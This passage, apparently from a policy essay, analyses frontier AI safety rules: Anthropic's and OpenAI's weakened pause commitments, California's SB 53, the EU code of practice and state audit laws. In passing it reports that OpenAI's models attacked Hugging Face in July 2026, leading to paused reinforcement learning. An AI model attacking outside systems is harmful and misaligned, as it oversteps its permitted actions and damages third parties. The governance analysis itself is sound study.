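| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause training or withdraw the model, subject to the footnote | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
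| Security against theft by states | Required for the most capable models | Recommended for the industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
| ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Public risk assessment | Summaries when it releases a model | A report on all its public models every three to six months |

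Both situations in the first row concern only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will also delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

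Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind Anthropic, which is when a pause would hurt the company most, because the competitor would use the time to overtake it.

Anthropic has since softened the wording a little. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Under version 3.4, from July, it will "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the two situations. A promise to consider a pause is hard to break, so it costs the company very little.

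The rewrite also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic (2026) says it will grade itself on these goals, but that they are not "hard commitments". By April it had reported meeting two of them, by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how long it keeps data.

### Requirements that changed as they came due

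Anthropic had loosened its policy before, sometimes just as a requirement was about to become inconvenient. Its log of changes, Anthropic (2026), records several examples:

- In 2024, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work.
- In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have standing access to the systems that process the weights, or can request access.
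- On 10 February 2026, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but added that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks that ASL-3 was meant to reduce. It had also published a report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which included some of what the old threshold would have required. Other changes strengthened the policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy, has been able to demand an external review of the company's risk reports.

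The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements had changed somewhat when they became inconvenient. That seems a fair description of the timing, whatever the merits of each change. A company cannot amend a statute in the month it starts to apply, so even a law that copied Anthropic's policy word for word would have limited Anthropic's freedom to change the requirements.

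### Anthropic's reasons and the criticism

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and a developer that stops alone may let less careful ones set the pace of development. It would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

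Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. The US government had meanwhile become less interested in safety rules. Some of the planned safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that defences against the most capable state attackers were not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

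Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep, and they value the new reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

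They still object that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted far more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report. They add that other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding anything in return. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress in most cases.

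The argument for honesty is a good defence of the rewrite, but it undermines the claim that laws cost leading companies nothing. Anthropic decided it could not promise an expensive precaution unless its competitors took it too. Its *p* for a long pause in the added-cost formula must therefore be well below 1, so a law requiring such pauses would cost it a great deal.

The cost would be lower if the law also stopped Anthropic's competitors. That would remove the fear of being the only careful company, which Wildeford described. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions suggests that it would accept some delays if its competitors faced them too. A law would work less well if it did not apply to some competitors.

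### OpenAI's clause and the late reports

OpenAI made its commitments depend on its competitors' actions ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The non-profit METR, which tests AI models, lists twelve published safety policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. This version allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

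These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which did not require Anthropic to stay ahead of the careless developer. But under either policy, a careless developer's behaviour could lead a more careful one to lower its own standard. A law that raised the careless developer's standard would make this less likely, a public benefit that a count of that developer's costs leaves out.

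Leading companies have also been inconsistent about publishing a safety report with each major model, a much cheaper practice. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's on Grok 4 both came out weeks after the models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

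These cases are less serious than withdrawing a promise to pause. Google and xAI eventually published, and GPT-4.1 may not have added much risk beyond that of OpenAI's other models. But the cases show that *p* can be below 1 even when a practice costs little, because a company in a hurry can postpone the paperwork or decide that a particular model is exempt. A law with a fixed deadline and a legal definition of the models it covers makes both harder.

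### Pauses that no statute ordered

Companies have sometimes accepted considerable costs voluntarily. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, although half a year earlier it had stopped promising to pause. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also abandoned plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

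These decisions are evidence that leading companies will keep some precautions that cost them money. But the decisions lasted only weeks or delayed a single product, and they followed incidents or worrying test results that the companies could hardly ignore. They provide little evidence about whether a company would stop for a year over a danger that had not yet appeared while its competitors carried on.

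OpenAI's pauses may not have been entirely voluntary, either. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop when the risk was unacceptable, as it had done before and as its Preparedness Framework required. In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project assumed that SB 53 made this framework binding. If it did, OpenAI could have broken California law by not pausing, even though the legislature never wrote a duty to pause.

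### What SB 53 holds in place

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the state to approve the change or anyone to accept the justification.

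SB 53's publication deadline is looser than Anthropic's voluntary rule. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day it takes effect, while SB 53 lets a company work under a new framework for up to 30 days before publishing it.

The word "material" also leaves room for argument, since the company is the first to decide whether a change is important enough to report. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it called this a minor revision to a footnote, though a security specialist might well have thought it material. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a similar change to a legally binding framework could start a dispute over whether it had to be reported.

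Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it would comply with SB 53, on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate voluntary document.

The law kept some safety practices in place. Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's list of risks, as Williams and Freund point out, but Anthropic's description of the compliance framework includes both. Anthropic cannot simply drop them from that framework, because SB 53 counts help with such weapons as a catastrophic risk and requires a large developer to describe how it approaches those risks. Anthropic must also keep publishing safety information about new models, even if it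 loses interest in the voluntary policy.

SB 53 requires developers to explain in a framework what they do about dangerous capabilities, but not to promise to pause. Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework mentions no such promise. The promise to pause was in a separate voluntary policy, which the duty to justify changes presumably does not cover.

Even if Anthropic had put the promise in the compliance framework, it could have removed the promise by publishing a new version with its reasons. The long explanation it published on the day version 3.0 took effect would probably have been enough. Anthropic had claimed that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning commitments quietly. The law does make that harder for commitments in the compliance framework, but it does much less to stop companies from abandoning them openly.

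How a law would affect Anthropic and a developer with weaker practices depends heavily on what the law requires. The costs in the table below are rough judgements based on Anthropic's policy since February 2026.

| What a law might require | What Anthropic does without the law | Added cost to Anthropic | Added cost to a developer without the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework of the company's own choosing | Publishes a detailed one | Low | Low |
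| Maintain safeguards like ASL-3 | Commits to keeping them whatever competitors do | Low | High |
| Defend against theft by states, or pause if safeguards are inadequate | Recommends strong safeguards to the industry but does not promise them alone | High | High |

SB 53 mostly belongs in the first row. It places little burden on Anthropic because it lets the company decide what its framework contains. For the same reason, it gives the public little protection against a company that decides to do less.

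The critics' argument fits the middle row best. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Anthropic already bears that cost and has promised to keep the safeguards. If a law required them, a competitor without them would have to hire or reassign a similar share of its staff. The public would also gain more from the safeguards than it does from a published document, so the same law could shift a large cost onto competitors while raising the minimum safety standard in a valuable way.

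A law in the third row would be expensive for every frontier developer, and Anthropic would have to do more than it does now to comply. Anthropic still favours something close to it. Version 3.0 recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's reasoning requires it to campaign harder for such rules, because Anthropic argues that no company can safely take the most expensive precautions alone.

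## The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, so American and Chinese developers must comply if they want European customers. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because it risked being the only careful company, and the Act reduces that risk. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

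### Voluntary code, compulsory duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Models with "systemic risk" are about as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

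The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a code of practice. The final version, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which should reduce its paperwork and give it more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show compliance another way. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) points out that this takes a lot of work, because the company has to prove that its own methods are as effective. It can also expect more inspections, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*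 (2025).

A company that refuses to sign therefore saves little of *c*, the cost of the practices themselves, and probably raises *a*, the cost of paperwork and legal exposure. Signing doesn't remove the legal exposure, since the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What the safety chapter adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety chapter's ten commitments. Many of them would have been familiar to leading developers. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker described the model reports the code requires as "basically system cards" and treated its safety frameworks as companies' existing frameworks under another name.

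In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared the chapter with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It also compared the companies' outside testing of particular models with the code's requirements. The table's last column is a judgement based on those comparisons.

| The code requires | What the companies had in 2025 | Does it go further than the leaders? |
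|---|---|---|
| A framework with measurable risk tiers | All five had thresholds of some kind | Slightly |
| Safeguards against misuse and theft | All five described some, Meta and xAI only in general terms | Slightly |
| Outside evaluation before release | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind arranged it; xAI said it had, without naming the evaluators; nothing found for Meta's Llama 4 | Yes, in the access and time it demands |
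| Separate roles for managing, monitoring and auditing risk | Anthropic and OpenAI had most of these; Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention audits | Partly |
| Full reports to the regulator | Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised to inform governments in some cases | Yes |

A developer can skip outside evaluation only if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. It must give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that 20 business days (four weeks) is enough for most evaluations. OpenAI listed nine outside groups that had tested GPT-5, but the longest continuous access it gave any of them before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI would probably have had to change its schedule, while Meta might have had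 to set up outside evaluation from scratch.

After releasing a model, a developer must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Developers are allowed to provide this access by publishing the model's weights, so the duty may cost less for those that already do.

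The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. A developer must send its framework, unredacted, within five business days of approving it, and a report on each new model by the time of release. The AI Office may accept the full model report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. That is more lenient than SB 53, which requires publication by the day of release. The model report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable, include random samples from the tests, and outline the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. In 2025, OpenAI had no written duty to tell any outside body that a model had exceeded the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk.

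The code's deadlines for serious incidents are tighter. Once a developer learns that its model was involved, it has:

- two days to report the incident if it badly disrupted critical infrastructure;
- five days if it was a major breach of cybersecurity;
- ten days if somebody died;
- 15 days if it did other serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face may fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical incident, but it looks like a cybersecurity breach under the code.

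The code requires a company to have one executive who monitors risk without also running research or products, and someone else who assures the board that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces these rules partly to best practice in other safety-critical industries. This weakens Dickinson's objection that standards copy large technology companies' own habits, at least for this part of the code.

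The most demanding measure may be the rule that a signatory can develop, release or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model. The measure makes no exception for a company with a careless competitor that is about to catch up. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The first three have signed the code, so they have accepted a duty similar to the promises they weakened or dropped. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the duty will be a small burden if the AI Office accepts lenient ones.

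### Which rivals would find it harder

The code repeatedly requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at the time. When a leading company finds a better way to test a model, it can raise the standard for everyone else, so companies that catch up must keep spending to stay compliant. SB 1047 would have worked similarly by letting a court compare a developer's safety protocol with its competitors'.

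Other provisions reduce the burden on rivals. Small and medium-sized companies can write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. A developer can use different security measures if they achieve the same objectives. The security commitment does not apply to models less capable than one anybody can download, so some developers behind the frontier avoid one of the most expensive practices on the list.

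The duty to guard weights also ends when a developer publishes them. The same question arose about Meta under the White House commitments, and the code settles it in favour of companies that release open models. These companies may still have trouble with the rule on acceptable risk, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They would have to be more certain about the risk before release than a company that can switch its model off.

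A company that lags behind on safety practices can also spend less on writing its framework. In August 2025, METR released an example framework based on the code into the public domain, so any company could adapt it (METR, 2025). The company would still have to pay for testing its models and protecting their weights, which make up most of the cost.

### What the companies lobbied against

If the leading companies wanted the code to burden their rivals, they would likely have resisted only the parts they did not already meet. The best evidence on this is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, based on interviews and confidential lobbying papers. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and they studied earlier drafts of the code rather than the final text.

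They found that Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made this change. The final code names four risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
2. loss of control;
3. cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation.

Anthropic's framework for SB 53 covers the first three. Google DeepMind has since added manipulation to its own framework. The compulsory list therefore ended up close to what leading companies were testing for anyway.

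Companies resisted the copyright rules most strongly. Early drafts would have required developers to check third-party datasets for copyright problems and make sure they had lawful access to protected works. Google and Microsoft objected that they would have to prove their compliance. The third draft replaced these requirements with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about the datasets. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted outside evaluation and measures to reduce risk, but far less. This is one anonymous person's impression, though it fits the critics' prediction, since the leading companies already arranged some outside evaluation.

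The companies also had unusual opportunities to object. The Commission invited model developers to dedicated workshops with the drafters, which about 350 other organisations could not attend. Fifteen of the invited companies were American, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Nemitz and Oueslati add that a few leading US companies later got exclusive access to the most recent text.

This evidence shows companies trying to keep their own costs down, but not trying to raise their rivals' costs. When Google and Microsoft got a duty removed or softened, their competitors benefited too. A leader that wanted to raise rivals' costs would have to defend or strengthen duties it already met. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no example of this, but its investigators were looking for companies that weakened the code, so they might not have reported one that asked for stricter testing.

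### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signing the safety chapter probably cost many of the other signatories nothing, because they have no model advanced enough for it to apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

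Meta refused to sign any part of the code. On 18 July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that it would hold back AI development in Europe and harm European companies that build on AI models.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades allow a rough test of whether the companies whose practices were furthest from the code were the ones that did not sign it.

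| Company | Overall safety grade | Grade for its safety framework | What it signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Whole code |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Whole code |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Whole code (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Nothing |
| xAI | F | D | Safety chapter only |
| Mistral AI | F | F | Whole code |

Meta did worse than the three leaders but better than xAI and Mistral, both of which accepted the safety chapter. Signing the code is one of the 37 indicators behind the grades, so if anything Meta's grade is lower for not signing. A bigger weakness in this comparison is that the panel graded the companies about a year after they decided whether to sign. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, Meta and xAI both got a D, and Meta had disclosed less about outside testing. Meta's gap in July 2025 may have been as large as xAI's, but xAI still signed the chapter.

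Mistral was among the European companies that asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, which the Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A year after the code came out, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a safety framework. Mistral may still have complied with the code, which requires a company to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risk. Signing the code is therefore poor evidence of a company's safety practices.

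Copyright could explain why xAI signed the safety chapter but not the copyright one. Meta also had reason to dislike the copyright rules. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that Meta used LibGen, a collection of millions of pirated books, to train Llama 3. But Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, so copyright can't be its whole reason for not signing.

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis, because nobody can know in advance what the AI Office will count as the state of the art. But without signing the code, Meta has only the Act's even more general wording to follow and no agreed way to show compliance, so uncertainty was probably not its only reason for refusing.

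Politics may have mattered more. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the final text existed, and that American companies used not signing to show support for a US government hostile to European digital rules. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist had said only that the company would not sign without significant changes. Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the code. On the available evidence, the size of Meta's gap may have contributed to its refusal, but it doesn't explain why Meta refused when xAI and Mistral did not.

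### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Legal exposure is therefore a much larger part of the added cost in Europe, and it grows with a company's size, so the leading companies have more to lose than most of their rivals.

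The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. At least some frontier companies therefore had to answer, regardless of their existing practices.

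The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. They now have to do work that others had already done. The Act had required the summaries for a year by then, and a company that ignored the duty had been saving money at the expense of those that complied. This weakens a possible objection that costs are being shifted onto these companies.

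Europe has also simplified parts of the Act without relaxing the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, that postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. From December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

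Under an older concession, those developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so it has two more years to bring that model into compliance than it would have had for a new one.

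## State laws that require independent audits

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Legislators in California and New York had considered the same requirement and dropped it. In September 2026 California passed two laws about the organisations that assess and audit AI, but the state still doesn't require any developer to hire one.

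| | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | California's SB 813 | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | The same | A state agency, and assessors that want its approval | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI rules |
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Main dates | In force 1 January 2027 | In force 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Agency must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 | Only registered auditors may work from 1 January 2029 |
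| Cost of a breach | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The same | Loss of approval | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |

### New York's RAISE Act

State assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued for it as a higher minimum standard. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he imagined a company that spends six months testing a model while its competitor spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. Bores compared the act with New York's cybersecurity rules, which he said "formalized what responsible companies already do".

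The bill he defended would have gone further by barring a developer from releasing a model if the developer's own tests showed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026. They aligned the act with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act no longer bars risky releases. It also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

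The amendments also helped smaller developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, reports that an earlier version covered some "distilled" models, which are trained cheaply on the output of larger ones, if the computing cost at least $5 million. The final version applies the main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that sponsored SB 53, told Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) that OpenAI had weakened the act by pressing Hochul to match California. If he is right, OpenAI's lobbying also saved some of its lower-cost rivals money, as Google's and Microsoft's had in Europe, so raising rivals' costs was probably not its main aim.

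Much of the final act is familiar from SB 53. The legislature even repeated California's finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers disclosed enough. But the text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds several duties and powers:

- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. California allows 15 days.
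- A large developer must file a statement every two years that names its main owners, or pay $1,000 for each day it is late.
- Large developers share the cost of a new state office that administers the act.
- The office can write rules and may consider requiring more reports.

These requirements are new even for the companies that lead on safety, though some would cost them little. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on an earlier version of SB 53. If New York's office cost the same and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $250,000 a year. The office's power to write rules could matter more, because no company can be sure what it will have to report in a few years. Anthropic had asked California to let regulators update SB 53 in a similar way.

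### What an Illinois auditor checks

SB 315 has the same computing and revenue thresholds as the laws in California and New York. CSIS thinks, based on outside estimates of how much computing each model took, that these thresholds cover only OpenAI and xAI. That list seems too short, since Anthropic has already published a framework to comply with SB 53, and developers don't always disclose how much computing they use.

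Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the title of SB 315 as enacted, an auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with one section of the law. That section requires the developer to:

1. publish a safety framework and follow it;
2. publish a report with each new model;
3. send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models it uses internally;
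4. make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't directly cover them.

The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else it reasonably needs, although the developer may insist that the auditor read the material on the premises and take no notes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must write a report that says whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

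The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good. As in California, each developer chooses what to promise, and a company with a short, vague framework gives its auditor little to check. If audits had been required during OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's more specific framework required the missing safeguards, and OpenAI would have had to publish the answer.

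A developer that refuses an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford these penalties, so compliance depends partly on companies not wanting to be seen refusing.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Several of the likely targets of SB 315 already let outsiders test their models. Auditors do a different job from testers, so this doesn't necessarily mean that an audit would cost these companies little.

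| | Outside testing | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this model help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack? | Did the company do what its framework and the law require? |
| What the outsider needs | Access to the model, ideally with fewer safeguards | Records, internal documents and staff to interview |
| Usual timing | Before or soon after a release | Once a year |
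| What can go wrong | The tester misses a dangerous ability | The company follows a weak framework perfectly |

A model can pass every test while its developer fails an audit, for example because the developer skipped a review that its framework promised. The reverse can also happen. Illinois treats testing and audits separately. A developer must describe how it uses outside testers and how involved they were with each model, but it doesn't have to use any. CSIS discusses both as third-party evaluations, which makes the Illinois audit requirement look more like existing practice than it is.

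Outside testing was common among the leading AI companies by mid-2026. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. A law requiring this testing would have cost those five companies little and would have cost a developer without an agreement more, so the critics' argument would have applied well to it.

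Developers that had already bought an audit like the one Illinois requires are much harder to find. The closest voluntary equivalent was probably Anthropic's promise, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to have a third party review about once a year whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. If Anthropic would have kept up those reviews without the law, its *p* is above 0 and the Illinois audit costs it somewhat less than the full price. It would still have to meet the state's rules on access, independence and publication, and face a fine if it didn't. OpenAI, which supported the Illinois bill, doesn't appear to have bought a comparable audit. Its *p* was therefore close to 0, like that of most of its rivals, so the claim that the proposer pays nothing doesn't hold for this duty.

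The audit could still burden smaller companies more than larger ones, because its price, like other fixed compliance costs, takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A developer that has just outgrown the exemption may also have little time to prepare, because from 2028 the audit requirement applies 90 days after a company first counts as large.

Preparing for an audit will also cost some developers more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI already had most of the risk-management roles that the European code requires, but Meta and xAI may have to build controls that an auditor can examine.

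### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 813 was originally more generous to developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that gave a developer immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model if a private body had certified the model. This could have given an advantage to companies that could afford certification, because their uncertified rivals could still have been sued over such harm.

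The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems, according to its text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers can legally decline to hire one, even if their rivals do. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audit may therefore give the developer some protection in court, but the law grants no immunity. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework".

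AB 1405, which became law on the same day, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they will have to register with the state, pay a fee and avoid relationships that could bias them. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. AB 1405 imposes no duties on developers, though they may pay for it indirectly if registration makes auditors scarcer or more expensive.

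The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". Its representative told legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards, so a register might make unreliable auditors look official, according to Citizen Portal, a website that reports on public meetings. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the same legislators that businesses couldn't function without audited financial statements. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both California bills and saw them as complementary.

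The comparison with financial statements helps the Chamber as much as the bill's supporters, because accountants have detailed standards to follow and AI auditors don't yet. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but an auditor may struggle to find any that cover a frontier safety framework. California isn't due to publish its criteria until the day the Illinois duty begins, and California's register may not open until a year later. When California's legislators were still considering audits for SB 53, they planned to delay them until 2030 because the industry was so small.

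The timing gives developers a chance to influence what auditors will look for. SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Dickinson's worry about companies supplying the wording of their own rules applies here, and it may matter more than which companies already have an audit. If the groups adopt one company's record-keeping as the standard, competitors organised differently could face higher costs every year. Including engineers from several competitors should make this less likely, but all the companies would benefit from an easy audit.

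### OpenAI's support for matching state laws

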